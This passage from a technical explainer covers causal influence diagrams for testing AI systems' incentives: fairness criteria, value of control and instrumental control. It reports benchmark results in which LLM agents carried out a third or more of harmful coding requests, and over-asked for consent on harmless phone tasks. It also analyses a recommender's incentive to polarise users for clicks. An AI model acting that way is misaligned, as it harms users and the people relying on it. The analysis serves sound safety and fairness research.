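- under every policy that the agent might follow at the other steps;
- under every optimal policy;
- under at least one optimal policy;
- under at least one policy of any kind.

Each case implies the ones below it. The system has an incentive to control the second dial under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. This distinction matters during training, when the system's behaviour is not yet optimal. An agent that has not learned to set the first dial has no incentive to control the second, so an incentive can appear partway through training even though the objective stays the same.

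The weakest case gives a cautious way to run the check. The analyst picks one decision, turns all the others into structure nodes with unknown functions, and applies the single-decision tests. Carey proves that any incentive these tests rule out is absent in all four senses. The analyst can repeat the procedure for each decision. It produces extra false alarms because the tests also allow for foolish behaviour at the other decisions, which a trained system might never show.

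### Systems that forget

When a system makes several decisions, what it remembers also matters. A diagram has perfect recall if the decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the agent observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. Many AI systems lack perfect recall. For example, a chatbot may lose the start of a long conversation because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

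A diagram is soluble if the system forgets only what is no longer useful. In an example that Carey takes from earlier work, a system making its second decision has forgotten what it observed before its first. The second decision can affect only one of two utilities, and the forgotten observation would add nothing to what the system knows about that utility, so the diagram is soluble. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's diagram could be soluble if the chatbot keeps a summary of everything it still needs.

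Soluble diagrams are easier to analyse because the analyst can work backwards from the last decision. The best rule for that decision depends only on the information available to the system at that point, so the analyst can find it, treat it as fixed and move to the decision before. Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt used this property in 2022 to give a complete test for useful observations in soluble diagrams.

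Working backwards fails for insoluble diagrams. On a news site, for example, one program might choose the headline and another the photograph. Neither sees the other's choice, and the developers train both to maximise clicks on the finished item. The best rule for headlines depends on the rule for photographs, and vice versa, so there is no last decision to start from.

No complete test for insoluble diagrams existed as of June 2024. Proving a test complete requires models in which losing an observation does harm. In an insoluble diagram, this means showing that no combination of rules for the separate decisions can make up for the loss. Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans did this for one class of insoluble diagrams, showing that observations the strongest existing test could not rule out can be useful.

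The existing tests for insoluble diagrams are sound but incomplete, so they can flag a useless observation as possibly useful but can't miss a useful one. This makes their incompleteness less of a problem for a safety check.

### Several agents

If other people or programs pursue their own goals, the analyst can draw them as part of the environment or as separate agents. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003 by assigning each decision and utility node to one agent. In 2023, Lewis Hammond and colleagues added the functions needed to answer counterfactual questions and called the result a structural causal game.

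Carey expects that modelling others as agents could rule out some incentives and reveal others. Rational opponents behave in a limited range of ways, so an analyst who assumes that everyone responds optimally to everyone else may be able to rule out incentives that a single-agent diagram allows. But agents may also react to each other's policies, not only to individual actions. For example, political campaigners might study how a recommender ranks posts and write the kind it ranks highly. The ranking policy would then influence the supply of posts through a path missing from the original diagram, and the recommender may have an incentive that the single-agent tests had ruled out. In mid-2024, Carey still described a full analysis of incentives with several agents as future work.

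### Finding the agent by experiment

The procedure so far relies on the analyst to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a way to find them by intervention. They start from the idea that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Researchers could apply this idea to the recommender by altering the site so that dull posts attract the most clicks, then retraining it. If the recommender starts to show dull posts, its policy has adapted to the consequences, so the choice of posts is a decision. A program that picked posts at random would keep picking them at random.

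A similar experiment identifies the utility. The researchers change how a variable comes about and remove its normal effects on everything else. If the policy still adapts, the system is pursuing that variable for its own sake. For example, where clicks lead to advertising revenue, a recommender trained on clicks would adapt to a change in how people click even if clicks no longer earned money, but one trained on revenue would not.

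Such experiments could catch developers who misdescribe their objective, but they require repeated retraining, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. They also still rely partly on the analyst's judgement. Carey hoped that this approach might settle cases such as the Q-learning program, where two reasonable drawings give different incentives, but he concluded that the answer still depends on which variables the analyst treats as ordinary quantities and which as the mechanisms that produce them.

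### Software and diagrams drawn by language models

James Fox and colleagues wrote PyCID, the Python library for causal influence diagrams. A programmer enters the nodes and arrows, and the software does the graphical analysis, which is useful when a diagram is too large to check by eye. The software can detect a loop but cannot check whether an arrow is correct.

Drawing a diagram in advance is hard for an AI agent that opens web pages or files, because nobody can list everything it will come across. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw the diagrams themselves. The method has three steps:

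1. The model receives the task and a list of available actions, and builds a diagram by calling functions based on PyCID. A checking function reports loops, disconnected parts and other structural errors.
2. The software converts the diagram to text and places it in the model's prompt. The model has to find its current stage in the diagram and work out how to act more safely and helpfully.
3. After each action, the model may add or revise nodes and arrows in the light of what it has seen.

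Hahm and colleagues tested this on three collections of tasks. The largest, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code to run or a request to write some. They compared a basic prompt, a prompt that told the agent to put safety first, and their own method:

| Model | Refused (basic / safety prompt / diagram) | Harm carried out (basic / safety prompt / diagram) |
|---|---|---|
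| GPT-4o | 18% / 31% / 47% | 70% / 54% / 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% / 26% / 48% | 73% / 46% / 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% / 42% / 51% | 64% / 43% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% / 22% / 35% | 73% / 60% / 52% |

The diagrams helped every model, although each still carried out at least a third of the harmful requests. On MobileSafetyBench, where the agent controls a simulated Android phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with diagrams refused 86 per cent of 35 high-risk tasks. But GPT-4o and Claude also completed up to 14 per cent fewer of 35 harmless phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for the user's consent before reading text messages. The gains over existing safety prompts were smaller on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks such as creating ransomware. All four models date from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

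These diagrams serve a different purpose from an evaluator's. In the paper's example of a coding agent, the utility nodes are helpfulness and safety, the goals the agent ought to pursue. An incentive check would instead need the objective the developers trained the language model on. The results therefore suggest that a causal diagram can help a model reason about consequences, but not that a model can draw an accurate diagram of its own incentives. More modestly, a human analyst could ask a language model to propose variables and arrows the analyst may have missed, then check each suggestion against the record of sources.

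### Processes that repeat

Ordinary causal influence diagrams are also awkward for systems that run indefinitely, because the analyst has to draw every round separately. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models to such systems. Its basic building block, the structural causal decision model, adds two features: earlier variables can limit which decisions are available, and some inputs can stay open, with no function or probability attached.

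Their opening example is a consumer who lives for two periods. The consumer starts with a bank balance $b_1$, earns an income $y_1$ and spends $c_1$, which leaves savings of

$$a_1 = b_1 + y_1 - c_1.$$

The consumer can't spend more than $b_1 + y_1$, an example of a limit set by earlier variables. Savings $a_1$ grow by a factor $R$, so the second period begins with $b_2 = R\,a_1$. The consumer then earns $y_2$ and does best to spend everything. Savings are the only link between the periods, so an analyst can solve the second period for every possible balance and use the answer to solve the first. With open inputs, an analyst can build and check such pieces separately and join them later. This could suit an AI product whose parts come from different teams.

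A structural causal decision process repeats one of these models indefinitely, with a variable that sets how much the agent values later rounds. Standard models of decisions under partial information assume that the agent draws rational conclusions from its observations. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption and can model how memories form, so an agent may choose what it remembers. An evaluator could use this to represent a chatbot that decides which notes to keep between conversations.

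The framework covers only one agent so far. Benthall and Lujan are developing software for it, called scikit-agent, and expect people to use it mainly to simulate economic policies, design information systems and model computing infrastructure.

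## Testing what a system has reason to react to

An evaluator can use the finished diagram to test which facts about a person would change an optimal system's decision. The test is mainly used to check fairness, but it also applies to safety, since developers may want a system to react to a shutdown instruction. For the grade predictor, the evaluator needs to know which inputs improve its predictions, what other information would improve them, and which changes in a student's circumstances would affect them.

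### Inputs that improve the decision

An observation is material if the system does worse without it. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the best expected utility in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ for the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision. Then $X$ is material if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

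Materiality depends on the numbers in the model, but the diagram's arrows alone can sometimes rule it out. An observation is nonrequisite if d-separation shows it to be useless, and a nonrequisite observation is immaterial in every model that fits the diagram. Suppose the predictor knows a student's high school and is considering the prediction "good". By d-separation, learning the student's gender would not change the chance that this prediction is right. The same is true of every other prediction, so the best prediction stays the same and gender cannot raise the predictor's accuracy.

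The criterion must account for the other observations, because an input that is worthless alone may be valuable in combination with them. Suppose a student's grade depends on a hidden coin flip. One input reports a second flip that has nothing to do with grades, and another reports only whether the two flips match. Neither input alone carries information about the grade, but together they reveal it. In the diagram, the report of a match is a collider between the two flips, so knowing it opens a path from the second flip to the grade. Researchers build examples like this one to prove that the criterion is complete.

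### Value of information

Materiality applies only to variables the system observes. To test any other variable, the evaluator adds an information link from it to the decision and checks whether it is material in the new model. If so, the variable has positive value of information, equal to the increase in the best achievable expected utility when the link is added. Carey gives the example of a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. The player expects 0.5 without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so the value of information is 0.5.

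The graphical criterion follows the same procedure of adding a link from the variable to the decision. A diagram admits value of information for the variable exactly when the variable is requisite after the link is added. The test doesn't apply to anything downstream of the decision, because the new link would create a loop in which the system would have to observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

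Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram does not have to be causal for either of these tests. It only has to represent the statistical dependencies correctly.

### Response incentives

A material observation affects what an optimal system does. Everitt and colleagues extend this idea to variables further upstream, which may affect the decision without being inputs. A policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X = x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables for which

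$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

For the grade predictor, each setting $\varepsilon$ describes one possible student. The predictor responds to race if at least one possible student would have received a different prediction had their race been different. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The word "every" excludes cases where an optimal predictor happens to use gender to break ties.

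A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction, the diagram without the links from nonrequisite observations, contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. The path is necessary because some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, a change in $X$ can alter the decision only by altering a requisite observation, which requires such a path.

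Proving the other direction requires a model in which every optimal policy responds. This is easy for race in the grade diagram. Suppose race is a fair coin flip, and high school, education and grade each copy the variable before them. The predictor can then be right every time, but only if its prediction matches race. The general proof constructs a model for any diagram with such a path, although the construction is more elaborate when the path from the observation to the utility contains colliders.

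Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, so an evaluator can test race and gender together. The set has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to some joint change in its members. The criterion requires a path from at least one of them.

### The grade predictor in numbers

According to the diagram, a model could have a response incentive on race, through the high school variable, but not on gender. With numbers, we can check whether a particular model has this incentive and what we would lose by removing it. The figures here are illustrative.

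Race is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are two high schools, 0 and 1, and a student's school matches the student's race with probability 0.8. A student from school 1 earns a good grade with probability 0.7, and a student from school 0 with probability 0.4 (these figures include the effect of education). The utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, so expected utility equals accuracy.

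Suppose first that the predictor observes the high school. For school 1, "good" is right with probability 0.7. For school 0, "poor" is right with probability 0.6. Half the students attend each school, so the best accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.65.$$

No other policy does as well, so every optimal policy predicts "good" for school 1 and "poor" for school 0. A change of race would change the school, and therefore the prediction, for at least 60 per cent of students, because 80 per cent of one group attend school 1 and only 20 per cent of the other. The probabilities don't determine the exact share, which could be as high as 100 per cent. Race has a response incentive whatever the exact share.

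Yet race has no value of information. A student from school 1 has a 0.7 chance of a good grade regardless of race, so adding race to a predictor that already uses school leaves its best accuracy at 0.65.

Now remove the high school from the inputs. Overall, the chance of a good grade is

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55,$$

so the best the predictor can do is to predict "good" for everyone, with an accuracy of 0.55. No path leads from race to the prediction, and the response incentive has gone. The high school was therefore material, and worth 0.10.

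Race, however, has become informative. The chances of a good grade in the two groups are

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{race } 1) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.64,$$

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{race } 0) = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.46.$$

A predictor given race as an input would predict "good" for the first group and "poor" for the second, and would be right with probability $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.54 = 0.59$. Access to race therefore raises the probability of a correct prediction by $0.59 - 0.55 = 0.04$.

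| | High school observed | High school removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Response incentive on race | yes | no |
| Best accuracy if race is added | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.04 |
| Share predicted "good", race 1 and race 0 | 80% and 20% | 100% and 100% |

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school, which removes the path from race to the prediction. The value of information that then appears is a warning about future inputs. Suppose race affects where people live, and a developer later adds a postcode that matches race 90 per cent of the time. The predictor could then reach an accuracy of 0.572 by predicting "poor" for one set of postcodes, and the response incentive would return. If the postcode matched race only 70 per cent of the time, "good" would remain the best prediction for everybody, and the postcode would be useless.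 Both cases have the same diagram, so a developer needs the numbers to distinguish them.

### The link to counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been had a sensitive attribute been different. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$ if

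$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of values $a$ and $a'$, and every set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that can occur together with $a$. The right-hand side is the chance that people with attribute $a$ and these observations receive decision $d$. The left-hand side is the chance that the same people would have received it with attribute $a'$.

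Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states an equivalent result. If the test finds no response incentive, a developer can therefore require this kind of fairness without losing accuracy; otherwise, fairness reduces accuracy. In the grade example, a fair predictor has to treat both schools alike, so its accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.55.

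Kusner and colleagues proposed a cruder test, which looks for any directed path from a sensitive attribute to the decision and flags gender as well as race. Such a path means that counterfactual unfairness is possible. The response incentive test identifies where training for accuracy could give the predictor an incentive to be unfair in this way.

### Disparities that training introduces

An optimal predictor can also treat groups much more unequally than the data it learns from. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing the average difference between two groups in the predictions $\hat{Y}$ with the difference in the true outcomes, or labels, $Y$:

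$$\text{introduced total variation} = \big|\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_0)\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_0)\big|.$$

In one example, a model uses job applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Mathematicians pass 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent. Among male applicants, 80 per cent studied mathematics and 20 per cent statistics, and the proportions are reversed among female applicants. Pass rates for men and women therefore differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But if the model must predict either "pass" or "fail" and is scored on the number of correct predictions, the optimal model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a difference of 60 percentage points.

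One of their proofs contains an even more extreme case, in which the attribute and the model's only input always agree and the two groups succeed 49 and 51 per cent of the time. The optimal predictions are positive for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the gap between the groups is 0.02 in the labels and 1 in the predictions.

The all-or-nothing scoring causes this amplification. If developers instead train the hiring model to minimise squared error, its best output is the probability of passing, which is 0.51 or 0.49, and the difference between men and women is the same in the predictions as in the labels. This doesn't always work, though. Ashurst and colleagues describe a music course whose final exam is unbiased but whose entrance test wrongly fails 10 per cent of talented women and no talented men. A model given only the entrance test result introduces a disparity of 0.05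 with all-or-nothing scoring and 0.04 with squared error. It would predict better if it were also given each candidate's gender, because failing the test is weaker evidence of a lack of talent for women than for men.

Giving the system each applicant's gender removes the disparity. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this holds in general for squared error and similar scoring rules, under which the best output is the expected label. The result is about averages, so not everyone benefits. The predicted chance rises from 0.10 to 0.14 for a woman who fails the entrance test, but falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for a woman who passes. The guarantee no longer holds if the university uses a cut-off to turn the probabilities into acceptances and rejections.

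A system can have a response incentive even if it introduces no total variation, as the grade predictor shows. When the predictor observes the high school, the rate of "good" predictions differs between the groups by 0.60 and the rate of good grades by 0.18, so it introduces a total variation of 0.42. If it gave probabilities instead, it would output 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the school. The group averages would match the true rates of 0.64 and 0.46, so it would introduce no total variation. The response incentive would remain because the probabilities would still depend on the school and hence on race.

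The reverse can happen too, because introduced total variation depends on correlation and a response incentive depends on causation. Suppose a student's birthplace affects both religion and high school:

religion ← birthplace → high school

Changing a student's religion would not change the school, so an optimal predictor has no response incentive on religion. The predictor could still exaggerate the difference in grades between religious groups. Under the graphical criterion of Ashurst and colleagues, a diagram admits an incentive to introduce variation exactly when some requisite input is d-connected to the attribute, even if no directed path runs from the attribute to that input.

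That condition is easy to meet, so a positive result is weak evidence. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met it and, using all-or-nothing scoring, found introduced variation above 0.01 in 20 per cent of them. A second set of 1,000 models met a stricter condition for expected-label scoring, and 16 per cent of those exceeded 0.01. Real systems are not random draws, so neither percentage estimates how often deployed models have the problem.

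### Is counterfactual fairness just equal rates?

Demographic parity requires each decision to be equally common in every group. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is little more than demographic parity. If they are right, auditors could skip the causal diagram and compare how often each group receives each decision.

Part of the argument is sound. If nothing in the diagram influences race, the two groups of students differ only in ways that race causes. A predictor that would give each student the same prediction whatever their race must then give both groups the same mix of predictions. The grade predictor that doesn't use the high school does this by predicting "good" for everybody.

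But equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. An input could equal a student's race for a random half of students and be the opposite for the rest. A predictor that copies this input would give "good" to half of each group, yet every student would have received the other prediction had their race been different. Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee equal rates either, as the birthplace example shows. A predictor that uses high school is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but it may predict "good" much more often for one religion than for another. The equivalence is therefore close for attributes such as race, if they have no causes in the diagram, and unreliable for attributes that share causes with the inputs.

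Where counterfactual fairness implies equal rates, it can seem too strict. It would require the university to predict good grades equally often for groups that earn them 64 and 46 per cent of the time. Its defenders see that requirement as the purpose. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains, using loan default as an example, that where race affects default, counterfactual fairness emphasises predictions that exclude information about unfair events.

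Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, raise a more serious version of the complaint. Suppose a school adds a fixed number of marks to one group's grades and deducts the same number from the other's. A university that knows each applicant's grade and group can undo the bias and admit people by ability. Changing an applicant's group wouldn't change the decision, because the grade and the correction would shift by equal amounts. Now suppose luck also affects each applicant's grade, and the applicant would have had different luck in the other group. The correction no longer exactly cancels the change in grade, and the only counterfactually fair policies ignore the grade.

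No data could show whether applicants would have had the same luck in the other group, so an auditor might have to call the corrected policy fair or unfair based on an untestable assumption. The response incentive test has the same problem because it uses the same definition. At the level of the diagram, it at least flags both cases for the evaluator to examine more closely.

### Can race be a cause?

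Drawing any arrow out of race in a causal diagram assumes that it makes sense to talk about changing a person's race while leaving other causes alone. In 2020 Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this assumption, mainly in the case of sex. They argued that some features drawn as effects of a social category are part of what the category is. If being sorted into certain schools is part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, then the arrow race → high school does not link a cause to a separate effect, and no intervention could change one without already changing the other.

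An evaluator can respond by narrowing the variable. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which they can vary, such as the name on an application. A response incentive on the name has a clear meaning. But a system could pass this narrower test while reacting to school, neighbourhood and everything else associated with race.

The objection has less force against tests that don't involve an intervention on race. Value of information depends only on what could be learned from knowing race, and introduced total variation compares averages between groups. The underlying difficulty remains, because somebody still has to decide who belongs to which group. Ashurst and colleagues list this first among the limitations of fairness measures, and also warn that narrow definitions can miss real injustice.

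### Fair and unfair paths

Women who applied to graduate programmes at Berkeley in the 1970s were less likely than men to gain admission. Gender therefore affected admission, which a counterfactual test would count as unfair. But women had tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates:

gender → department → admission

Silvia Chiappa argued in 2019 that if applicants choose their departments freely, this disparity does not make the college unfair, and that only the effects of gender through other paths matter. In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser had also proposed restricting fairness requirements to particular causal paths.

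A response incentive makes no such distinction, because it is present whichever path carries the influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* left a path-specific version for later work. In practice, an evaluator can list the paths from race to the decision in the minimal reduction and consider whether each is acceptable. The grade predictor has only one such path, through high school. Whether it is acceptable depends on why race affects schooling and what the university owes to students from worse schools, and an evaluator can't answer either question from the diagram.

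Even a path that looks acceptable may carry an unfair effect. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, human reviewers consider mathematics and statistics degrees equally valuable and score both at 5, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. A model learns to predict the scores from the degree alone. Since 80 per cent of mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of statisticians are women, the model gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. Gender therefore has an effect of 0.72 on the prediction through degree, although it has no effect on the reviewers' scores through degree. An auditor who had approved the use of degrees in advance would have missed this effect.

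Value of information suggests another way to judge such cases. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues compared two universities that both let department choice influence admission. The first has no reason to find out an applicant's gender, while the second may have one and may be interested in department choice because of what it reveals about gender, so only the second looks discriminatory. The evaluator doesn't have to label any paths but must know what the university is trying to achieve, which Everitt and colleagues consider about as difficult.

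*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* combines the two ideas and treats a decision problem as having unfair incentives only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. This lenient rule clears both versions of the grade predictor, including the one that predicts "good" for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. It would flag the admissions test whose scores depend partly on coaching, because race affects the score and would also help the predictor to interpret it. Oddly, the remedy in that case might be to tell the predictor each applicant's race, as with gender in the music example.

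### Testing the objective for fairness

Jørgensen and colleagues also start from value of information, but use it to judge the utility function instead of the decisions. The evaluator first names some *essential features*, which would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if they were strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The utility function is fair if a decision-maker who knew all the essential features would gain nothing by also learning the attribute. The system may not observe these features. When hiring a doctor, for example, an essential feature could be the recovery rate of the doctor's future patients.

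Jørgensen and colleagues motivate the new test with an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer has a reason to guess from age and gender who will take it. Because future leave has no causal effect on the application, every hiring policy is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, and a response incentive test would not detect the problem. The new test does detect it, because information about leave would still be valuable to the employer if quality of work is the essential feature. Jørgensen and colleagues repair the objective by replacing hours worked with the difference between an employee's hours and the average for people with the same leave status.

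They prefer this to imposing a fairness rule on the decisions, since a system with an unfair objective can obey the rule and still act unfairly. Suppose a college knows each applicant's ability and group, and cares only about admitting members of one group, whose abilities vary less than the other's. Equalised odds, a common fairness rule, here requires the college to treat applicants of equal ability alike. The college's best policy under that rule is to admit everyone of middling ability and reject the most able, because applicants of middling ability are more likely to belong to the favoured group.

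The first of their two main experiments simulates 100,000 applicants to a mathematics department that admits half of them. About a third belong to a disadvantaged minority. The department sees each applicant's group, mathematics test and résumé score, and wants as many graduates as possible. With the test score as the essential feature, this objective is unfair. To make it fair, Jørgensen and colleagues deduct 0.070 of a graduate for each majority applicant admitted:

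| | Original objective | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The department loses 97 graduates overall and gains 394 from the minority.

The second experiment uses court records on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, given their age, sex, race, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and the COMPAS score. The essential feature is the seriousness of the charge, and the original objective is to minimise squared error. Adding race to the seriousness of the charge improved predictions (p = 0.003), so this objective failed the test. Jørgensen and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to each African-American defendant's predicted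 risk, just large enough to remove the advantage of knowing race.

Over 20 random splits of the data, the mean predicted risk for African-American defendants fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while for white defendants it stayed at 0.43. The mean squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for a model that predicts the same risk for everybody. With squared error, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the prediction lowers the best prediction by $\lambda/2$. The average $\lambda$ was 0.27, so the new objective subtracts roughly 0.135 from each African-American defendant's predicted risk, or less where the result would fall below zero. This correction requires race as an input, which a ban on using protected characteristics as inputs would forbid.

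The test's result depends heavily on which features count as essential. In the admissions experiment, the original objective would have been fair if graduation itself had been the essential feature. Jørgensen and colleagues rejected that choice because, without résumé scores, the department would then demand higher test scores from minority applicants, which they thought might seem unfair. They acknowledge relying on such intuitions, and they treat their criterion as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

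The grade predictor shows both points. The objective is fair if high school is an essential feature, because race then adds nothing, but unfair if no feature is essential, because race is then worth 0.04. The smallest repair of this kind is a bonus of 0.08 for each prediction of "good" for a student of race 0, which makes "good" at least as rewarding as "poor" for both groups when race is the predictor's only input. But the bonus would make the objective pass the test without changing any predictions. A predictor that has the high school as an input would still predict "poor" for everyone from school 0, because "good" would earn it only 0.464 on average and "poor" would earn 0.6.

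## Testing what a system has reason to influence

The fairness tests identify facts that change a system's decision, while tests for manipulation and tampering identify things that the decision changes. The second kind is easier to apply to a diagram. Information can flow both ways along an arrow, since rain makes the ground wet and wet ground is evidence of rain. A search for useful information therefore needs d-separation. Influence only flows forwards, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so to find what a decision can influence, the evaluator mostly has to follow the arrows.

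### Value of control

A variable $X$ has value of control if the system could do better by setting $X$ itself:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) < \max_{g} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_g).$$

The left-hand side is the best expected utility the system can reach through its decision alone. The right-hand side is the best it can reach if it also chooses $g$, a new rule for determining $X$ from the variables that already have arrows into it. The model with that rule in place is $\mathcal{M}_g$. The value of control is the difference between the two sides.

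A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn, would benefit from controlling the weather because it affects the grass. He would also benefit from controlling the forecast, because a more accurate forecast would help him water at better times. He would not benefit from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, even if he notices it before deciding. Its arrival could affect the grass only through his decision, and the minimal reduction deletes the link from the newspaper to that decision because it gives him no useful information.

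In the recommender's diagram, every variable apart from the decision has a path to clicks, so every one admits value of control. Even the user's original opinions do, though the recommender cannot change them. Value of control is therefore a poor guide to how the recommender will behave now, but it is more useful as a warning about what the system might influence if it later gained new powers.

### Instrumental control incentives

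An instrumental control incentive requires a variable to be both useful and within reach. $X$ has one if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

Everitt and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, $X$ has an instrumental control incentive.

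A diagram admits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

decision → … → $X$ → … → utility

If the first half of the path is missing, the system's decision cannot change $X$, and if the second half is missing, changing $X$ cannot affect utility. The difference in the formula is zero in both cases, so the test is sound. To prove completeness, Carey builds a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the decision and utility are each 0 or 1. The best decision is 1, but holding $X$ at the value it would have had if the decision were 0 reduces the utility to 0.

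In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks meet the criterion. The result for opinions should worry the designers. Clicks qualify because the path may end at $X$, but that result is trivial, since any system that can affect its own utility has a reason to do so.

### The recommender in numbers

Suppose a political post always polarises the user who sees it, and an apolitical post never does. The chance of a click depends on the post and on the user's opinion (the figures are illustrative):

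| | Polarised user | Unpolarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The recommender can get 0.6 with a political post or 0.4 with an apolitical one, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. To test the user's opinion $O$, the evaluator works out the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{O_d}$ one piece at a time:

1. The actual decision $D$ is the political post, and it stays the same throughout.
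2. The alternative decision $d$ is the apolitical post.
3. $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have held after the apolitical post, which is "unpolarised".
4. $\mathcal{U}_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks when an unpolarised user sees the political post, which averages 0.3.
5. The actual average, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}]$, is 0.6.

The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion because the chance of a click on a political post would be 0.3 if the user's opinion stayed the same, but is 0.6 when the post polarises the user. The chance of a click on an apolitical post is 0.4, so the political post gets more clicks only because it polarises the user.

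The evaluator would need an experiment to estimate the 0.3. The site's ordinary records would not contain it, because everyone who sees a political post becomes polarised.

Opinion has no value of control in this model, even though it has an instrumental control incentive. The best of the four outcomes is 0.6, which the recommender already reaches, so setting opinions directly would gain it nothing. If a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable, it also admits value of control for that variable. But in a model with specific numbers, an evaluator who calculated only the value of control would miss the incentive when the system's influence is already complete.

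Testing variables one at a time can also miss an incentive. Suppose a political post makes the user both polarised and angry, and either effect is enough to raise the chance of a click to 0.6. Cancelling both effects lowers the chance to 0.3, but cancelling only one leaves it at 0.6, so neither variable alone has an instrumental control incentive. Carey therefore defines the incentive for sets of variables, and in this example polarisation and anger have one as a pair.

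### Side effects

A recommender can change people's opinions without gaining anything from the change. Users may prefer the more persuasive posts from the start. Suppose political posts bring an expected reward of 0.6 and apolitical posts 0.4, whatever the user's opinion. The optimal recommender still shows political posts and polarises its users, but it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on their opinions.

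Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover such cases. The evaluator chooses a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure $\delta$ of the distance between two values of $X$, and a threshold $c$. An impact incentive is present if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $X$ further than the threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

Here $X^{\pi}$ is the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$. If the distance is 1 when opinions differ and 0 when they match, a baseline of showing only apolitical posts gives an average distance of 1. If the site was already showing only political posts and the evaluator uses that as the baseline, the distance is 0 and the incentive disappears. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which the evaluator has to defend.

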